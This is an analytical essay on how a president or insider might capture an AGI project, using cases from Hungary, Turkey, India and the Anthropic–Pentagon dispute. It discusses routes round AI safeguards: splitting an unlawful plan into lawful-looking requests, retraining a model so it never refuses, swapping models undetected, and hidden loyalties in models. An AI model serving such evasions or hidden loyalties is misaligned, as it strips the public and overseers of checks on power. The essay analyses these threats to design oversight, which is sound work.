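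Trump tried to speed this up in August 2025 by announcing that he had fired Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. He cited false statements she allegedly made on mortgage applications before joining the Fed, which she denies. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to keep her in office while the case continued, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026).

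The law allows a president to remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook*, Chief Justice Roberts rejected the administration's claim that courts can't review what the president counts as cause. He held that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A governor must also see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. Trump's post saying that Cook "must resign, now!!!" did not meet that standard.

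A footnote in the ruling leaves Trump free to try again. He began doing so in October by setting up a "committee of inquiry", as PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and an agency head he appointed. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) describes a letter in which the committee reserved the right to hold Cook's absence from the hearing against her. Her lawyer called the process a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

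The Fed model has so far protected Cook, who still had her seat nearly 15 months after Trump first tried to remove her. But the president's appointees now judge the charges against her, and her protection depends on judges being willing to scrutinize those appointees' findings.

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't copy the model for AGI anyway. The Fed's exception rests on a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the 1790s, and an AI agency would have no such history. Congress couldn't simply give the project to the Fed either. As Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) notes, the Court warned against assigning the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". A project that served the armed forces would raise another problem because the president is their commander-in-chief.

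One safeguard Forethought suggests is requiring the legislature to approve both the appointment and the removal of a project's top officials. In the United States, the Senate can confirm such officials, but the Supreme Court has held since 1926 that Congress can't make their dismissal depend on its consent. An older design, used for the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, might have a better chance. The president appointed five of the bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. A company set up this way might be harder for a president to capture, but private shareholders would hold most of the control.

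### Clearances, secrecy and access

A president who can't easily fire an engineer could withdraw the engineer's security clearance instead. American courts have left such decisions almost entirely to the executive since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. In January 2025 Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former intelligence officials because of a letter they had signed during the 2020 campaign. He also targeted the clearances of lawyers at several firms he considered hostile. Four of the firms sued, and federal judges ruled for all four.

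Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting of the project's staff, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Foreign spying is a good reason for this, but the same vetting could exclude anyone likely to refuse an unlawful order.

Secrecy would make such abuses hard to notice. Rozenshtein describes this problem as a "double black box", a term from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks. Classification hides the system from outsiders, and the few who can see it may not understand how it reaches its decisions. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) add in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that there would be fewer leaks. Soldiers and officials helped to reveal the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, but an AI built to protect government secrets would not reveal such acts by default.

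One remedy is to give Congress, the courts and auditors access to the same AI as the executive and the right to see how the executive uses it. The same article discusses whether government AI could send automatic updates to congressional committees, report abuses to Congress or comply with court orders without waiting for an official's approval. Another possibility is an AI auditor that inspects a classified system and reveals only whether the system broke the rules.

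Parliamentary access would work better as a right of the minority, because a government's majority can vote down an inquiry, as Hungary's did in the Pegasus affair. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry even if the majority opposes it.

Auditors need similar protection. Trump could fire inspectors general because they worked inside the executive branch. Only Congress can remove the head of its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that officers whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so a congressional auditor could inspect an AGI project but couldn't give it orders.

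All these outsiders would need reliable records. Forethought recommends logging who uses the AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Congress, courts and allied governments could each keep the approved fingerprint and compare it with that of the model in use, as long as someone they trust has access to the computers.

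Records helped to end Nixon's presidency. His taping system had recorded him discussing the Watergate cover-up, and he resigned about two weeks after the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the tapes. But getting the tapes depended on Nixon obeying the order, and one of them already had an unexplained gap of 18½ minutes. Logs of an AGI project would be safer if copies went to another branch of government as soon as the logs were created.

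### Money and suppliers

Congress could in principle cut off a captured project's funding. The president's veto makes this difficult, and an AGI project could also earn its own income by selling access to companies. Financial independence helps protect the Fed from politicians, but in a project run by the president, it would mainly protect the president from Congress. A law could require the project to send all its income to the Treasury, and could fund the project's auditors for several years at a time. Trump's success in withholding foreign aid suggests that the auditors' money should not pass through the executive.

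A government could also buy AI from several companies. Forethought recommends this especially for the armed forces, since a hidden loyalty in one supplier's system would not affect the others, and the systems could monitor each other. Contracts can also limit how officials use the AI, and a government can't change the terms alone. A single national project would lose most of these benefits. As a compromise, Forethought suggests letting several companies adapt and sell the models the project trains, though a flaw in the original model could affect every version.

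Separate suppliers can later merge. In November 2018, the owners of more than 400 pro-government media outlets in Hungary gave them to a single foundation. Orbán's government declared the merger of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. A president could similarly justify merging AI companies on national security grounds, and the argument would be more plausible.

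### Emergencies and postponed elections

Emergency powers could let a president bypass many of these rules. Rozenshtein notes that more than 40 national emergencies are in force in the United States and that courts usually defer to presidents during them. Most past crises eventually ended, but he expects constant AI-enabled attacks to justify emergency powers permanently.

He suggests that an emergency should end after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews it. At present Congress has to pass a resolution to end one, and the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 over his border wall. Changing the default would help when another party controls Congress, but it would do little when the majority is loyal to the president. After the 2016 coup attempt, for example, Turkey's parliament extended the state of emergency seven times, by three months each time.

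South Africa's constitution is stricter, requiring 60 percent of the National Assembly to approve every extension of a state of emergency after the first. Even this rule might not have stopped the extensions in Turkey, where 346 of the 550 members of parliament, or 63 percent, had voted for the original declaration.

The project could also make a leader's control over the AI lapse if an election didn't take place. It could encrypt its models so that they ran only with a permit that expired soon after each scheduled election. For example, nine people, including judges, state governors and leaders of both main parties, could each hold part of the key. A president would need six of them to renew the permit, so any four could shut the system down by refusing. No government is known to have built this for AGI, and a leader who controlled the buildings might get around it by copying the models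 while they were unlocked.

The bigger weakness is that modern leaders seldom postpone elections. Orbán, Erdoğan and Modi all held theirs, so this safeguard would never have applied to them. Extending it to unfair elections would require the keyholders to make a judgement that even specialists dispute. Postponing an election can also be legitimate. Ukraine did not hold the presidential election due in 2024 because its law forbids elections under martial law, and shutting down a defence system then would have helped Russia. A postponement rule would still be worth having against the most blatant abuse, provided it made an exception for a real invasion.

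### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The remaining and most direct power is deciding what the AI will and won't do. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an AI would be loyal to its user only within those limits. The paper calls an AI that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman".

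The idea comes from the ordinary law on people who act for others. Employees must generally follow instructions, but they have no duty to follow unlawful ones and can be personally liable if they do. The same principle applies to soldiers. The Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution in 2024, but Ghiotto (2025) points out that an order to kill a rival would still be unlawful, so the armed forces would have to refuse it.

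The threat of prison gives people a reason to comply with this duty. AI agents have no innate fear of punishment, according to an article in Lawfare, and legal immunity often protects governments and their officials from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to build lawfulness into the system in advance, so that compliance doesn't depend on the threat of punishment.

Older proposals for lawful machines assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current models can read laws and court rulings as written, look up changes and, in hard cases, ask a lawyer. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is difficult to establish in an AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could instead ask whether the AI did the forbidden act and whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

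Following existing law may still not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. An official can read a few protesters' public posts without doing harm, but a system that reads everyone's posts and ranks people by their opposition to the government can be harmful even if no law forbids it.

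Some developers already publish rules that go beyond the law. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, tells them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares the models to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have historically needed. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. But Anthropic's constitution doesn't fully cover some of its specialised models, companies can rewrite their rules, and a state project would write its own.

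In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster and to make sure it is controllable and respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). Obedience to the chain of command protects against a rogue general, but it doesn't protect against a rogue president, because the president is at the top of that chain.

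A president could also split an unlawful plan into requests that each look lawful. He or she might ask the AI to check 200 tax returns, then separately ask it to list the donors to an opposition party. Forethought accepts that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, so it wants people to review the logs as well.

Retraining is an even more serious threat. Whoever controls the training process can produce a version that never refuses, so a president who had captured the project's leadership might be able to remove the safeguard entirely. Forethought proposes having separate teams write the rules, prepare the training data and train the model, and requiring several people's permission before anyone uses a version without the usual limits. The fingerprint would let outsiders tell if the model had been swapped.

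Legal limits that commanders can't override could also weaken the military. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether an enemy could exploit them, for instance by making a lawful target look like an unlawful one. That is a reason to make the limits on domestic use much stricter than those on fighting a foreign army. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising.

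### What if the leader changes the law first?

A law-following AI would follow new laws as well as old ones. It would have refused to help Yoon's soldiers stop South Korea's National Assembly from voting, because the constitution protects that vote. But in Hungary it would have put Orbán's electoral districts into effect once parliament had approved them, and in Turkey it could have compiled the lists of public employees to dismiss, because the emergency decrees had the force of law. Law-following AI is therefore a much better defence against a sudden seizure of power than against a gradual one.

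A president may not even need a new law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that the rest of the executive branch normally treats as binding. A 2002 opinion defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could use very harsh methods, and the department withdrew it two years later. If an AI accepted such opinions as law, the president's own lawyers could authorize it to do things it would otherwise refuse as illegal.

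The AI could instead treat the courts as the final authority, but courts sometimes disagree about which of them has the last word. When Turkey's Constitutional Court ordered Can Atalay's release, the Court of Cassation refused to comply. Turkey's constitution makes the Constitutional Court's rulings binding on everyone, so an AI could have worked out which court to obey. It would have had more trouble in Hungary, where the government had filled the highest court with its own choices.

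Developers could also give the AI some rules that no ordinary law can override, such as a ban on helping to cancel elections. But a company or a past majority would then decide which valid laws the AI ignores. Such rules can also hinder attempts to restore democracy. For example, an AI that refused to help any government remove judges early would make it harder for Péter Magyar to repair the damage Orbán did.

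Delaying changes to the limits on a state AGI may be better than banning them permanently. Sweden changes its fundamental laws only after parliament has approved the change twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule could apply to an AGI project. If parliament loosened the limits on using AI against opponents, courts or elections, the AI would keep to the old limits until voters had a chance to replace the government.

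Hungary's history suggests that this could matter. If the same delay had applied to its election law, Fidesz would have had to fight the 2014 election under the old rules. Its two-thirds majority that year depended on the new "winner compensation", though nobody can know how it would have done without the change. But a delay wouldn't help much once a leader had made elections unfair by other means. A simple majority could also repeal it unless the constitution or someone outside the government's control protected it.

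Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but still expects them to reduce the danger considerably. Some leaders may be opportunists who would seize power only if it looked easy. Trump's conduct in January 2021 fits this view, since he backed down when the Justice Department's leaders threatened to resign. Orbán was more patient and kept changing the rules for more than a decade.

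### Shared control with allied democracies

A leader who can change any law at home still can't change the laws of other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, gives this as a reason for several democracies to run an AGI project together, since the others could oppose a member government that became more authoritarian. It proposes fixed voting shares and a temporary agreement that the members would have to renegotiate after some years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

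Aschenbrenner also wants allies involved, partly as a check. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use nuclear weapons against a third country without the other's consent. The precedent isn't encouraging. The agreement was secret, so most members of Congress knew nothing about it when they passed a law in 1946 that largely ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

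Britain had little that the United States still needed. Allies would have more influence over an AGI project if they held something essential, such as part of the key to the models. They already have some leverage through computer chips. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of them. But cutting off new chips wouldn't stop a system that was already running. The United States may also never agree to a foreign veto, and an ally could backslide too. Shared control is probably the hardest safeguard for a president to remove, but also the hardest to establish.

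### Is it undemocratic to insulate the project?

All these safeguards take some power away from elected officials, which Americans have argued about before. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank, which he considered a corrupt institution that served the rich. He made the veto an election issue and won easily. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court partly blames his campaign against the bank for the financial panics that followed, but even if that is right, voters had heard the argument and backed him.

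Independent officials can also protect a former ruler, which is the worry about the appointees Orbán left behind in Hungary. An AGI board with long terms and wide powers could do even more damage, because it might leave a defeated leader's allies in control of the country's most powerful technology.

This argument is strong against a board that runs the project, but much weaker against people who can only inspect it or block a few specific uses. An elected government could still decide whether the AI works on medicine, defence or tax collection, and how much to spend on it. It could not use the AI to spy on opponents, choose which of them to prosecute, or interfere with elections. Winning an election gives a leader the right to govern until the next one, not to decide who can compete in it. Jackson's opponents were free to campaign against him, and these limits would preserve that freedom.

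Letting both the government and the opposition choose overseers can reduce the problem of loyalists. Suppose the leaders of the largest governing party and the largest opposition party each name three inspectors, who leave when that party loses its position. If a defeated ruler's party became the largest opposition party, the three inspectors it had named in government would leave, and it would name three new ones. Inspectors from either side could demand the project's records but could not run the project. Because they would have no executive power, American courts would also be more likely to uphold this system than a board modeled on the Federal Reserve.

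A new government may have good reason to investigate the old one for corruption, but an AI might not be able to tell this apart from persecution of the opposition. If the rules barred the AI from helping, human investigators and prosecutors would have to do the work, which would be slower and might let some guilty people escape punishment.

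## Would private ownership keep AGI out of the same leader's hands?

Private ownership would slow a leader's attempt to control AGI and make it easier to notice, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined leader. In Hungary and Turkey, businessmen friendly to the government came to own most of the large private media, and the state rarely had to nationalize anything. In India, a tycoon close to Narendra Modi took over a television network critical of his government, though nobody has shown that the government arranged it. The leading American AI companies are far richer than these media companies, but they depend on their government in some of the same ways.

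### Hungary: friendly buyers

In 2018, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA) absorbed Hungary's pro-government media. *Consolidation of the pro-government media in Hungary* (Frynia, 2018) reports that people close to Fidesz ran the foundation, including one of the party's MPs. It planned to own or control about 500 outlets, including two television news stations and a network of regional dailies.

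Businessmen don't usually give their companies away, but Fox Business' *Huge pro-government media conglomerate formed in Hungary* reports that Orbán's allies had bought or founded most of these outlets in the previous few years. The government helped them by advertising heavily in friendly media and little in critical outlets, which made the critical outlets less profitable and therefore cheaper to buy.

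Even a very rich media owner struggled to hold out against Orbán's government. Lajos Simicska had built much of the early pro-Fidesz media, but he fell out with Orbán in February 2015 and his outlets turned against the government. His businesses then lost state contracts and advertising. Two days after Fidesz won the April 2018 election, he announced the closure of his newspaper, *Magyar Nemzet*. That summer he sold his television station, which soon joined KESMA. The International Press Institute, a press freedom group, describes how Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán, and other businessmen competed to take Simicska's place.

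The buying took about four years, and the merger took days. In Daily News Hungary's *Government Info Centre*, the government says it exempted the merger from competition review because saving print media was in the public interest, and that it had made 21 such decisions under the same law. Newspapers were losing money, but that doesn't explain why the exemption also covered a television station and an internet company. Hungary's Constitutional Court upheld the exemption in 2020.

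### Turkey: tax fines, a state loan and seizures

Turkey's largest media group, Doğan, angered Erdoğan in 2008 by reporting on a corruption case at a charity linked to people close to his party. He told his supporters to stop buying its newspapers. In February 2009 the tax authority fined the group about $500 million over the sale of shares in its television business, and more fines followed. An article from that November, later republished by The World (2017), puts the total fines at $3.3 billion and reports that the founder, Aydın Doğan, planned to sell five newspapers to the German publisher Axel Springer.

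That sale fell through. Doğan fought the fines in court, settled for a much smaller sum in 2011, and sold two newspapers that year to a venture that included the Demirören group, an energy and construction business. The government always said the fines were ordinary tax enforcement, and Doğan may well have owed some tax, but their size and timing suggest that tax wasn't the only motive.

On 22 March 2018 Demirören bought the rest of Doğan's media for $916 million, partly with a loan from the state-owned Ziraat Bank. Media Ownership Monitor puts the loan at $675 million, while Duvar English's *Demirören's credit arrears to Ziraat Bank exceed 25 million dollars* cites state auditors who put it at $800 million. By the end of 2022 Demirören owed $920 million and had fallen behind on its payments, even after the bank rescheduled the loan. So the public paid for much of the takeover. The new owner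 dismissed experienced journalists and replaced editors, and coverage became pro-government across the group, as the Reuters Institute found.

Nine years passed between the first fine and the final sale, but Erdoğan's government moved much faster against owners it accused of financing Fethullah Gülen. In October 2015 a court put the companies of the Koza İpek group under trustees, and police forced their way into its television stations days before a general election. After the coup attempt of July 2016, an emergency decree allowed companies seized this way to be run by the state fund that normally handles failed banks. The fund eventually controlled about 1,000 of them.

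The owners lost control of their businesses at once but kept legal title until a court confiscated it, so these seizures weren't formally nationalizations. Some owners went to prison and others left the country, including Akın İpek of Koza İpek, whom a British court refused to extradite in 2018. Property rights protect an owner only if courts enforce them, and the 2016 purge had removed thousands of Turkey's judges and prosecutors.

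### India: an old loan

NDTV was one of the few large Indian television networks that still often criticised Modi's government. Its founders, Radhika and Prannoy Roy, held 61.45 percent of the shares, partly through a holding company called RRPR. In 2009 RRPR had borrowed about 4 billion rupees from VCPL, a shell company with almost no assets. Newslaundry (2022) reports that the loan gave VCPL the right to take nearly all of RRPR's shares.

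In August 2022 the Adani group, whose founder Gautam Adani has long been close to Modi, bought VCPL and used that right. Nishith Desai Associates' *Adani's Hostile Takeover of NDTV* divides the takeover into three steps:

1. VCPL converted its rights into shares of RRPR, and so gained 29.18 percent of NDTV for 19.9 million rupees (about $240,000).
2. The Adani group offered to buy shares from NDTV's other investors.
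3. It bought most of the founders' remaining shares.

According to the founders' account in an NDTV stock-exchange filing, VCPL acted without consulting them or getting their consent, and they learned of it only that day. VCPL gave them two days to hand over the shares. They replied that the market regulator had barred them from trading until late November, as Newslaundry reported, and later that the tax authority had frozen RRPR's holding (Outlook Business' *Need IT Department Nod For Transfer Of Shares To Adani Group*). The Adani group rejected both arguments. The Roys gained about three months, but on 30 December, after the group had become the largest shareholder, they sold most of their remaining shares to it.

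The Roys had agreed to the loan's terms, so the takeover was legal. But they had also been under official pressure for years. In 2017 federal investigators raided their home over a different loan, and in 2024 the agency asked a court to close that case for lack of evidence. A leader doesn't have to order a takeover like this to benefit from it. Several of NDTV's best-known journalists left, including Ravish Kumar, who now broadcasts on YouTube.

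An AI company should be harder to buy than a television network. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars, so no businessman friendly to the leader could acquire Google with a loan from a state bank. Smaller AI companies that need constant new funding are more vulnerable to a takeover, and NDTV's history suggests that owning a majority of the shares isn't much protection if a lender can claim them. A government can also use fines, contracts and licences to put pressure on companies of any size.

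### Public stakes in American companies

The US government's purchase of part of the chipmaker Intel is the main precedent for public stakes in AI companies. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan met Trump at the White House a few days later and kept his job. On 22 August the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to Intel in grants and a secure-chip contract.

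The government is formally a passive investor in Intel, with no board seat and an agreement to vote with the board on most matters. Supporters from both parties, including the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, argued that taxpayers deserve a return when they subsidise a company. That is a fair argument, but the government became one of Intel's largest shareholders within about two weeks of the president publicly threatening its chief executive, and without a new vote in Congress.

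Trump's remarks in June 2026 about public stakes in AI companies, and the 5 percent of each firm that Sam Altman reportedly offered in July, raise the same issue on a larger scale. A 5 percent holding can't outvote other shareholders, but it would give whoever manages it a reason to ask for meetings, information and favours, and it could make a company reluctant to quarrel with the president. A president would gain very little influence from a fund that held non-voting shares and paid its income directly to citizens, but could gain a great deal from a fund that the president chaired, as Erdoğan chairs the Turkey Wealth Fund. A company might also want the government as a shareholder, in the hope of gentler regulation or a rescue if it ran out of money.

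### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is the best test so far of whether a private AI company can refuse a president. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed and mostly undisputed history of the dispute.

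Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself.

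On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress had created to address sabotage by hostile powers. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would be calling Anthropic dangerous while insisting that it could not do without the company's product.

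Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't cooperate. Hegseth announced that no firm doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access within hours.

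Hegseth argued partly on democratic grounds, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Many people who distrust Trump would agree that a company shouldn't be able to veto a military operation. One of Hegseth's officials said that Anthropic had expected the department to call it for permission if it needed an exception. But Anthropic had offered to help the department switch suppliers, so it wasn't trying to force the armed forces to use Claude on its terms.

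Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government explained the ban only in a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced it. The memo cited a risk of hidden "backdoors", but the government later conceded that Anthropic had no such access. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, one of his senior officials emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

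The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the parallel designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

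The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes any American firm to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

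**The cost of refusing.** More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. It survived, helped by an injunction within a month and by its many customers outside government. A company that sold mainly to the armed forces might have had to give in.

Anthropic's refusal also had less practical effect than the argument over it suggests. Its restrictions were only contract terms. The company couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off after delivery. A leader willing to break the contract could have done so without Anthropic knowing. The company could still decline to supply the next model, which matters while AI is improving quickly.

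### The White House accord

Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

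Outside audits could help against a captured company, for example by finding hidden instructions that make a model loyal to one person. But signing is less voluntary when the president who asks for it also controls contracts and export licences. The companies may have signed because they agree with the terms, which are mild, so it is hard to tell how much pressure they felt.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That would make it harder for companies to abandon their promises. But unless the rules were specific and courts could review each penalty, it could also give a president a new way to punish companies. For example, a company that refused to help with surveillance might be failed on an audit in retaliation.

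### What private ownership adds

Competition among several owners protects democracy, but it also weakens that protection by letting a government turn to another company when one objects. Hours after Trump's order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its terms reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Hegseth had told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

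Suppose four companies have AI good enough for some abusive project, and each has an even chance of refusing to supply it. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent, so the leader will very likely find a willing supplier. But if the leader has an even chance of capturing each company, the chance of capturing all four is also about 6 percent, and any company left independent can sell AI to opposition parties, newspapers and courts. Private ownership is therefore better at preventing the government from monopolizing AI than at keeping AI away from it. In practice the companies' decisions wouldn't be independent, because each would see what happened to the others.

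A private company can sue the government in its own name, and Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after filing. Private companies also have stronger speech rights than public employees. The government asked Judge Lin to apply an easier test for it to meet, the one courts use when the state disciplines its own staff and contractors for what they say. She declined because the ban went far beyond ending a contract, and held that the government would have lost under that test as well. A court would probably apply that test to an engineer who criticised a state AGI project from inside, and the engineer might also lose a security clearance.

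**Staff can leave.** After the head of Index, then Hungary's leading independent news site, was dismissed in July 2020, more than 70 of its journalists resigned. They soon founded Telex, which later reported on Orbán's emergency decrees and his defeat. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, even though it competes with their employers.

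Staff can leave a private company more easily than a secret state project, and they have other employers to go to. Their freedom to leave would be a weaker safeguard if AI did most of the research, because the company could then carry on without its best people.

Taking over private firms one by one usually takes longer than giving orders to an agency. Doğan held on to most of its media for nine years, long enough for three general elections that Erdoğan could have lost. The Roys lasted four months and Koza İpek about a day. So private ownership doesn't guarantee any particular delay, because its length depends on how much the courts will tolerate. Even a few years might not be enough if AI became much more powerful in that time.

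### Companies still need the state

AI companies need things from governments such as export licences, electricity connections, visas for researchers and approval for mergers. A president can slow any of these down for reasons that sound respectable. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for the export licences they needed. Most AI companies depend on Nvidia's chips, so pressure on Nvidia can affect many of them too.

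The state can also depend on companies. When Trump fell out with Elon Musk in June 2025, he suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts concluded that the armed forces and NASA couldn't do without most of them. A company that the state can't replace has a better chance of resisting a president, whether good or bad.

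Most companies will probably give in before a dispute reaches court. Groups representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning or a hearing. When a firm drops a restriction because of that fear, there is no ruling and often no news story, so Anthropic's case may make private resistance look more common than it is.

### Who checks the owners?

Private control can also concentrate power in people no one elected. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions. This was a minor case, at a private company, of the singular loyalty that worries Forethought. Musk had also spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign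 and then led DOGE, which gave him access to government data for several months while he ran xAI.

Boards are supposed to restrain chief executives. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Employees' freedom to leave can protect a company from a president, but in this case it stopped the board from restraining the chief executive.

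Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, describes another arrangement. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have their own holding company, which holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They can give away their other shares without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

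This would make Anthropic very difficult to take over the way Adani took over NDTV. A billionaire friendly to the president could buy every publicly traded share and still not control the company. The same rules leave public shareholders almost powerless if the founders misuse the technology or make a private deal with a president. The trust could object by replacing directors, but it doesn't answer to voters either, and its powers can be amended. A president who wanted Anthropic's cooperation would have to persuade or frighten only a few people, whose names are public.

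## When is state control riskier than private control?

State control is riskier when a future president is more likely to use AGI to seize power than a company head or other insider would be under private ownership. In a simple model with illustrative numbers, state control becomes the riskier option when the chance that a would-be autocrat takes office exceeds about 12 percent. Other reasonable guesses could move that threshold to 3 percent or to 30.

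### The case for state control

The most ambitious argument for state control assumes that AGI would soon lead to far more capable systems. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to develop them might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. Such a project would in effect be a government, which company law was not designed to control.

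Someone has to decide what the AGI does when its written rules are unclear. In a company, that would be the chief executive or the board. A chief executive with direct control would be close to a dictator. A board might not help much, because the chief executive could outwit it, make a deal with the largest shareholders, or ignore it once nobody was strong enough to enforce its decisions. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to those shareholders, who are a tiny part of society. Democracy is the best method tried so far for controlling political power, and a government has a much better claim to such power than a company.

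Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that an AI company's chief executive might not need employees' help to overthrow the government, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He also notes that the United States lets companies make parts for nuclear weapons but never lets them hold a finished weapon.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that ownership of AI is a question of sovereignty. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them. Part of his case is that outsiders can't see into the labs. When a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, the public can't tell whether the company is building something that dangerous or exaggerating to impress investors.

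That is a strong complaint about private control, although a classified state project might be harder to see into. Ackerman is less fair when he claims that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. He is describing a draft bill that would let regulators block a model above that threshold, which isn't the same as permitting smaller harms.

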